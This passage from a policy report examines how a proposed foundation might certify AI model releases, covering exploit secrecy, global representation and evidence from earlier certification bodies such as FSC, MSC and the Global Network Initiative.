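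An assembly cannot choose between pass marks of 99% and 99.9% without knowing what difference it would make, and whoever explains the difference can influence the choice. If the foundation's staff selected all the experts, they could get the answer they wanted. Companies and civil society groups should each be able to call some of the experts, and assembly members should be able to ask for others.

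### Secrecy and the duty to give reasons

The panel postponed Heron's general sale because evaluators had found a new way to bypass the model's filters. Publishing the details at once would teach attackers the method, but if the panel published nothing, Larkfield's customers could not tell whether it had delayed the sale because of a real danger or to favour a competitor.

The risk of a leak grows with the number of people who see a secret. If each person has an independent 0.1% chance of leaking it, a panel of five has about a 0.5% chance of a leak, while an assembly of 150 has about a 14% chance. This is a good reason to withhold working exploits from a large assembly, but it doesn't justify hiding the fact that the exploits exist or how the panel responded.

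Delaying publication can resolve part of the conflict. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in software, normally gives the maker 90 days to fix a flaw before it publishes the details. Similarly, the panel could first announce that Heron had passed the set test but failed against another method, then describe that method once Larkfield had fixed the problem. Delay would not work for published weights, because the flaw would remain in every copy, or for instructions that help someone make a biological weapon, so some findings should probably never be public.

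When the panel cannot publish its full reasons, the foundation could borrow a practice from British courts. When the government relies on secret evidence to deport someone, a security-cleared lawyer called a special advocate sees the evidence and argues for that person, but generally cannot discuss it with them afterwards. A few cleared representatives of civil society could likewise read the panel's full reasons and challenge them in private. They could not tell their own organisations what they had seen, so the public would have to trust their judgement. But at least one person outside the companies and the panel would have checked the reasons.

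Companies will also ask for secrecy to protect their commercial interests, and sometimes to avoid embarrassment. The assessed company should not decide what to redact, as Anthropic did when it redacted METR's assessment. The foundation could let Larkfield request redactions, rule on each request itself, and publish how many it accepted because the information was dangerous and how many because it was a trade secret. If it withheld 40 passages as trade secrets and two as dangerous, readers would know that most of the redactions protected Larkfield's business rather than public safety.

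### People and governments outside the United States

Most of the world's population cannot vote for the US Congress any more than for a private foundation's board, although an attack with Heron could shut down a hospital in Kenya as easily as one in Ohio. A foundation that gave seats to groups from their countries would offer these people at least an indirect voice, which a US federal agency would not. This is one of the better arguments for a private body, but it fails if the founders fill the civil society seats with organisations from Washington and London.

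People in different regions may also want different rules. Landemore contrasts a Western emphasis on individual privacy and precaution with a greater emphasis in Africa and India on development and control over national data. Delaying a model's release may seem prudent in California, but an African government could see it as another way of keeping useful technology from its people.

A global assembly would make this disagreement hard to ignore. If it had 100 members chosen in proportion to population, about 18 would come from India, 17 from China and only four from the United States. American developers might refuse to follow its advice for that reason alone. Members from authoritarian countries might also be afraid to contradict their governments, even if they were chosen at random.

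Several organisations are trying to bring such deliberation into international institutions. Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign supported by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, and others, wants local assemblies to feed into global talks. In July 2026 it sent recommendations for the next UN dialogue on AI governance. The campaign's Social Science Research Council report, *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*, warns that AI governance will otherwise lack legitimacy and risk a public backlash. Landemore also wants the United Nations to convene the final assembly, so that technology companies do not end up owning a process they began.

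Without waiting for an assembly, foreign governments can make their recognition of the foundation's certificates conditional on seats for their own civil society groups, tests in local languages or a place on a monitoring board. A small country would have little bargaining power, since a developer could do without its market. The European Union or a group of large developing countries could ask for much more, especially while the foundation was new and needed their recognition.

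## What earlier company and civil society bodies achieved

Companies and civil society groups have run joint bodies since the early 1990s, long enough for researchers to check whether they work. Few of these bodies have measured their own effects, and outside studies disagree.

### A review of forty bodies

The broadest review is MSI Integrity's *Not Fit-for-Purpose* (2020). MSI Integrity, a research group that grew out of a human rights clinic at Harvard Law School, spent ten years studying "multi-stakeholder initiatives", which companies govern together with outside groups. The review covered 40 initiatives that set international standards, including the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC). More than 10,000 companies took part in them.

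The researchers interviewed hundreds of people and read over 1,500 pages of rules and policies to find out whether each body protected the people its standards were meant to help, such as farm workers or families living near a mine. They examined who governed each body, how it checked its members and handled complaints, and what evidence it had of its own effects. They mostly did not visit farms and mines to measure conditions there.

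Of the bodies that disclosed who sat on their boards, 98% included both companies and civil society, but only 13% included people from the affected populations. Civil society groups were usually short of money and staff, and they needed company votes to pass any major reform. Companies could also delay reforms they disliked until civil society groups had no more time to spend on them.

Monitoring was weak too. Most of the bodies required no unannounced inspections. Eighteen could discipline members, but only 11 of those published a list of members they had suspended or expelled. Of the 27 with a complaints procedure, seven disclosed specific outcomes and four published the number of complaints. In the previous five years, five of the 20 oldest bodies had directly measured their effect on the people they were supposed to protect.

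MSI Integrity concluded that these bodies help companies and their critics learn from each other but have failed to hold companies to account. It wants governments to treat the existence of such a body as a sign that a law is missing.

"Time to bury MSIs? Not so fast", a reply in the Harvard clinic's series *Rethinking MSIs*, disputed this verdict. There are good reasons for caution. People tend to set up these bodies where abuses are already serious, so finding abuses there later is weak evidence of whether the body helped. A missing rule about surprise inspections is a bad sign, but it doesn't measure harm. The alternative was also often no regulation at all. FSC's founders, for example, acted after governments at the 1992 Rio summit failed to agree on a treaty against deforestation. And by 2020 MSI Integrity had decided to campaign for companies owned by workers and communities, which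 may have made it less patient with reforms that leave ordinary companies in charge.

Still, its figures on disclosure are hard to explain away. It would cost an AI foundation almost nothing to publish how many models it refused, how many complaints it received and what it did about those complaints.

### Forest certification and the problem of who volunteers

Some of the best studies of certification are in forestry, because satellites and cameras can record what happens in a forest without the owner's cooperation. But owners choose whether to apply for a certificate, which can make certification look much more effective than it is.

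Comparing certified forests with uncertified ones can overstate the effect of certification, because careful owners may be more likely to apply. Suppose certified forests lose 1% of their trees a year and uncertified ones lose 3%. Certification would appear to have prevented two thirds of the loss, but it prevented none if the certified forests were already losing only 1% before they applied. Such comparisons can also understate a program's effect when worse performers are more likely to join. In the chemical industry, companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to join Responsible Care.

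In *Does Eco-certification Stem Tropical Deforestation?* (2015), Blackman, Goff and Rivera Planter tried to remove this bias for FSC certificates in Mexico. The risk of bias was high because the first promoters of certification there deliberately approached forests that were already well run. Certified forests also tended to be farther from cities and have fewer people living nearby.

The study used yearly satellite data on forest loss from 2001 to 2012 for 64 forests that had been certified at some point and 2,946 that never had been. It compared each forest before and after certification, which removes the effect of anything that stayed the same, such as a steep slope or a conscientious manager. It also matched each certified forest with up to four similar uncertified ones in the same region. A third version of the analysis used only forests that were certified at some point and compared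 their certified years with their other years.

None of these comparisons showed a statistically significant effect on deforestation, nor did separate tests for northern and southern Mexico. Blackman, Goff and Rivera Planter (2018) reached the same conclusion in the journal version, published three years later.

Certification may still have had an effect. Forests in the study lost only about 0.1% of their area a year, so there was little loss to prevent, and the estimates were imprecise. In the matched comparison, the best estimate was a slight increase in clearing due to certification, but the data were also consistent with a reduction of roughly a quarter. Certification may also have improved things that satellites cannot detect, such as working conditions.

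But other evidence from Mexico suggests a modest effect. Blackman and colleagues had earlier analysed more than 1,000 corrections that FSC's inspectors demanded at 35 Mexican forests. Most concerned minor procedural matters, and they dealt more with social, economic and legal issues than with changes on the ground. The team also found six earlier studies from various countries that tried to account for which forests volunteer for certification. Of the three that looked at deforestation, only the one from Indonesia found that certification reduced it.

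Zwerts, Sterck and colleagues (2024) counted animals in central Africa and got a much more encouraging result, reported in *FSC-certified forest management benefits large mammals compared to non-FSC*. They paired seven certified logging areas in Gabon and the Republic of Congo with the nearest similar uncertified ones and set up 474 automatic cameras, which took nearly 1.3 million photos.

The cameras recorded mammals 1.5 times as often in the certified areas. The ratio was 2.7 for animals over 100 kilograms and 2.5 for forest elephants. There was no difference for animals under 10 kilograms, which suggests that hunting explains much of the gap, because hunters prefer large animals, which recover slowly. The researchers also found fewer cartridges, snares and hunting camps in the certified areas. FSC-certified companies close old logging roads, ban the transport of wild meat, supply workers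 with other meat and pay for rangers.

The study's weakness is that nobody had counted the animals before certification. Pairing the areas made their terrain and distance to villages similar but could not remove differences between the companies. The certified areas belonged to five companies, and a company willing to pay for rangers may have been more careful from the start. Another certified company refused to let the researchers in. Zwerts and colleagues accept that they cannot say which measures mattered.

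The two results are compatible. A logging company controls its own roads and can search its own trucks, so certification can plausibly affect how much people hunt. In Mexico, communities owned most of the forests, and whether people cleared land there probably depended on many things besides how the forest managers worked. For AI, this is an argument for setting standards for what a developer directly controls, such as its filters and the security of its weights, and for measuring those first.

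### Why Greenpeace International left

Greenpeace International helped found the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) and announced 25 years later that it would not renew its membership (Greenpeace International, 2018). It was no longer confident that FSC alone could consistently guarantee enough protection, especially in countries with weak governance. It wanted every certification scheme to publish its inspection reports and maps of the areas its wood came from, so that outsiders could check them.

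Greenpeace International made some of these criticisms more harshly elsewhere. Fox News' *Greenpeace leaves sustainable wood certification group* quoted its complaint that FSC had become a "tool for forestry and timber extraction". The article also mentioned Korindo, which held FSC certificates while clearing rainforest. A campaign group filed a formal complaint about Korindo in 2017, and FSC cut ties with the company in 2021.

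After leaving the FSC, Greenpeace International still told companies that needed fresh wood fibre to buy FSC-certified fibre and do extra checks of their own. Greenpeace USA remained a member. FSC US's *Statement about Greenpeace International* (2018) presented the departure as decentralisation, with national offices now deciding for themselves. This was true, but it omitted Greenpeace International's loss of confidence in the FSC.

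In an open letter published by Earthsight, an environmental investigations group, early FSC supporters complained that industry was drowning out the environmental members. FSC's environmental chamber can block any motion at the general assembly, but the assembly normally meets only every three years, and in between, inspectors decide how strictly to read the standard in each forest. A civil society group with a veto over the standard can therefore still lose most of the arguments about how to apply it. On an AI foundation, such a group would also need some power over individual reviews, such as the right to demand a second test.

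### The Marine Stewardship Council

The Marine Stewardship Council (MSC), which certifies fisheries, began as a joint project of the conservation charity WWF and Unilever, then among the world's largest buyers of frozen fish. They announced it in 1996, four years after the cod fishery off Newfoundland collapsed. WWF wanted fish stocks to survive, and Unilever depended on them for its future sales.

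Unilever and WWF set up the Marine Stewardship Council (MSC) in 1997, and it became fully independent of both in 1999. Many fishermen and smaller charities had distrusted a standard controlled by a multinational and a rich conservation group. Unilever still helped the MSC after giving up control, because its promise to buy all its fish from sustainable sources by 2005 gave fisheries a reason to apply for certification, although the company missed that target.

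This sequence could suit AI. Two or three developers and a large charity could start a foundation quickly, provided its charter set a date for them to give up control. The date would have to be in the charter because a release standard would restrain the developers themselves, which gives them more to lose than Unilever had. Unilever bought its fish from others, so the standard mostly restrained its suppliers.

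The MSC also chose not to copy FSC's voting chambers. A board of trustees makes the decisions, and a council drawn from industry, science and conservation groups advises it. Each fishery hires and pays its own certifier, and the MSC earns most of its income from fees on labelled fish, so certifiers and the MSC both earn more when more fisheries pass.

Critics think the results of formal objections show that the Marine Stewardship Council certifies fisheries too leniently. Outsiders can object to a planned certification before an independent adjudicator. In 2013, Claire Christian and colleagues, working with groups that had filed objections, reviewed the first 19 and found that only one had stopped a certification. They blamed loosely worded principles, which certifiers could interpret generously. The low success rate is weaker evidence of leniency than it looks, because some objections may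 have been poor and others led to changes short of refusal.

Researchers have also disagreed about the condition of MSC-certified fish stocks. Rainer Froese and Alexander Proelss calculated in 2012 that 31% of the certified stocks with enough data were overfished and still being fished too hard. The MSC replied that they had used a stricter definition of "overfished" than fisheries managers normally use. In the same year, a team that included MSC staff compared 45 certified stocks with 179 uncertified ones. It found that 74% of the certified stocks were above the size that gives the largest sustainable catch, compared with 44% of the uncertified ones. Froese and Proelss nevertheless advised shoppers to keep buying certified fish, because healthy stocks were several times more common among certified stocks.

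The 74% figure has the same problem as the forest comparisons, because a healthy fishery can pass more easily than a depleted one. It may show that the label is fairly accurate, but not that the label improved any fishery. This is a serious limitation for a body that wants to save fish, since uncertified boats keep fishing. A release panel that developers had to obey would mostly need to be accurate. If it could reliably tell safe models from dangerous ones and keep the dangerous ones off the market, it would have done its job even if no developer changed its practices. If developers were free to ignore the panel, it would have the same limitation as the MSC, because they could still release models it had rejected.

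### The Global Network Initiative

The closest precedent in technology is the Global Network Initiative (GNI), founded in 2008. It deals with how companies respond when governments want them to censor users or hand over their data. A few years before GNI was founded, Yahoo gave the Chinese authorities data about the journalist Shi Tao, whom they then imprisoned, and Google censored its Chinese search engine.

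The Global Network Initiative (GNI) draws its members from companies, civil society organisations, academics and investors, and all four groups have seats on its board. It has grown to 125 members, according to *GNI Releases 2025 Annual Report* (Anjum, 2026). Google, Microsoft and Meta are among them.

According to the *Assessment FAQ* of the Global Network Initiative (GNI), an assessor accredited by its board examines each member company every two to three years. The assessor reviews the company's policies and then a set of real cases, to see whether staff followed the policies when a government made a demand. The assessor may not take a job with the company for 12 months afterwards. The company can correct factual errors and suggest redactions before the board sees the report. The board then decides whether the company is making "good-faith efforts" to follow GNI's principles and is improving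 over time. If not, the board can demand corrections, place the company under special review or, eventually, expel it.

This is a lenient test. A developer whose filters stopped 60% of attack requests last year and 70% this year could pass a similar one. GNI's leniency is reasonable, since a large company gets thousands of government demands a year and no assessor could check them all. A release panel would review only one model at a time, so it could be stricter.

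Every company passed the first two rounds of Global Network Initiative (GNI) assessments. Access Now's *Access welcomes the first round of GNI assessments* reported that the board cleared Google, Microsoft and Yahoo in the first round, and Global Network Initiative (2016) announced that Facebook, Google, LinkedIn, Microsoft and Yahoo had passed the second. GNI does not appear to have published a finding against any company since. Perhaps only companies that expect to pass will join, but if every company passes, the public cannot use the results to tell a good company from an adequate one.

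The published reports don't help much with that. GNI combines the cases it describes and removes the names from most of them. This protects companies' ability to resist excessive government demands, according to GNI's *Assessment Reports* page. That is a good reason, because a government that read how a company had stalled it would know how to counter that next time. Assessors have also had trouble getting full access to information. In the first round, companies withheld some of it, saying it was confidential legal advice, according to GNI's *Public report on the independent assessment process for Google, Microsoft and Yahoo* (2014).

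The latest round of assessments is somewhat more informative. *Insights from the 2025 GNI Public Assessment Report* (Anjum, 2026) describes recommendations to named companies among the six assessed in 2025. One was that Zoom set up a dedicated human rights team under a senior manager. Another was that the African telecoms company MTN simplify its human rights handbook so that non-expert local staff can use it. These procedural suggestions are useful, but they do not show whether any user was safer as a result. They came out in November 2026, 10 to 22 months after the companies finished their assessments.

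The Electronic Frontier Foundation (2013), an American digital rights group and founding member of GNI, resigned from it in October 2013, after Edward Snowden's leaks about the National Security Agency showed that the US government was giving internet companies secret orders they could not mention. The group had signed joint statements that relied on what companies told it in confidence about the security of their products. It now knew that the companies might be legally barred from telling it the truth, and it doubted that even an independent audit would find what a government had hidden.

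The resignation letter credits initiatives like GNI with much of the improvement since 2006, including the reports many large companies now publish on how many government demands they receive. It is hard to know how much of this GNI caused, since companies outside GNI publish such reports too.

An AI foundation could easily face the same problem. The US government already uses a classified process to decide which models have advanced hacking abilities. If officials found a flaw in Heron and classified it, Larkfield might not be allowed to tell the panel. The foundation could not prevent this, but each certificate could state that it excludes anything the law forbids the developer to disclose, so that civil society members would not be vouching for more than they knew.

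NYU's Center for Business and Human Rights also left the Global Network Initiative (GNI). In *NYU Center for Business and Human Rights resigns its membership*, Labowitz and Posner (2016) complained that GNI lacked money, staff and a shared vision, and wanted a credible and transparent way of evaluating companies. Companies have also left, including Vodafone, whose *Global Network Initiative (GNI) assessment* page refers to its "previous membership".

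These departures resemble Access Now's resignation from the Partnership on AI. The critics who leave are often the ones who asked the hardest questions, yet the body's voting rules remain balanced after they leave. A foundation should probably publish every civil society member's resignation letter, along with its own reply.

### What the better cases had in common

The table sets these bodies beside the Bangladesh Accord, which unions and brands ran together, and Responsible Care, which belonged to industry alone.

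| Body | What someone measured | Result | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| FSC in Mexico | Forest loss | No detectable effect | Imprecise estimates |
| FSC in central Africa | Mammals on camera | 1.5 times as many sightings | Careful companies may have volunteered |
| MSC | Size of fish stocks | 74% of certified stocks above the target size, 44% of others | Healthy fisheries pass more easily |
| GNI | Companies' procedures | No known failures | Outsiders cannot check |
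| Bangladesh Accord | Hazards repaired | About nine in ten | No comparison with other factories |
| Responsible Care | Toxic emissions | Members improved no faster than others | Covered only part of the programme |

The most convincing successes are the Bangladesh Accord and Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) certification in central Africa. Both required physical changes that inspectors could see, such as installing fire doors or closing roads. Both also had buyers in richer countries who cared about the result, and inspectors who returned to check. By contrast, the Global Network Initiative (GNI) assesses good faith, and the Mexican inspectors mostly asked for better paperwork.

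Two cases are weak evidence for a rule, and concrete duties and repeated inspection have not always been enough. MSI Integrity points out that factories have burned down or collapsed after passing an audit. A joint body probably has little chance of success without these features, but they do not guarantee it.

### How AI differs

With only a few frontier developers, a foundation could inspect all of them, which no forestry scheme could do. But nobody could then run a study like the one in Mexico, because there would be almost no companies outside the foundation to compare with. If three of five developers joined, and after some years those three had the fewest serious incidents, this would happen by chance one time in ten, because there are ten ways to choose three companies out of five. In central Africa, large mammals were more common in the certified forest in all seven pairs, which would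 happen by chance one time in 128.

The foundation could get better evidence by experimenting on its own reviews. If it reviewed 20 models a year, it could choose ten at random for an extra week of attacks by a second team, then count the serious faults that users found in each group of models over the next three months. After two or three years it would have some idea whether the extra week was worth the delay.

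The earlier bodies could also work slowly. An FSC certificate lasts five years, with yearly checks, and GNI assessments happen every two or three years. If a frontier model came out every three months, there would be eight to 12 releases between one GNI assessment and the next, and 16 in the four years between the complaint about Korindo and FSC's break with the company.

All of these bodies have worked mainly by finding faults and getting companies to correct them. A factory owner can fit a fire door after a bad inspection, a logging company can close a road, and an overfished stock often recovers if boats stay away long enough. This approach could work for a model that Larkfield sells through an API, because Larkfield can still change the filters or withdraw the model. If Larkfield had published Heron's weights, the foundation could withdraw its certificate the next day, but that would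 not affect the copies people had already downloaded.
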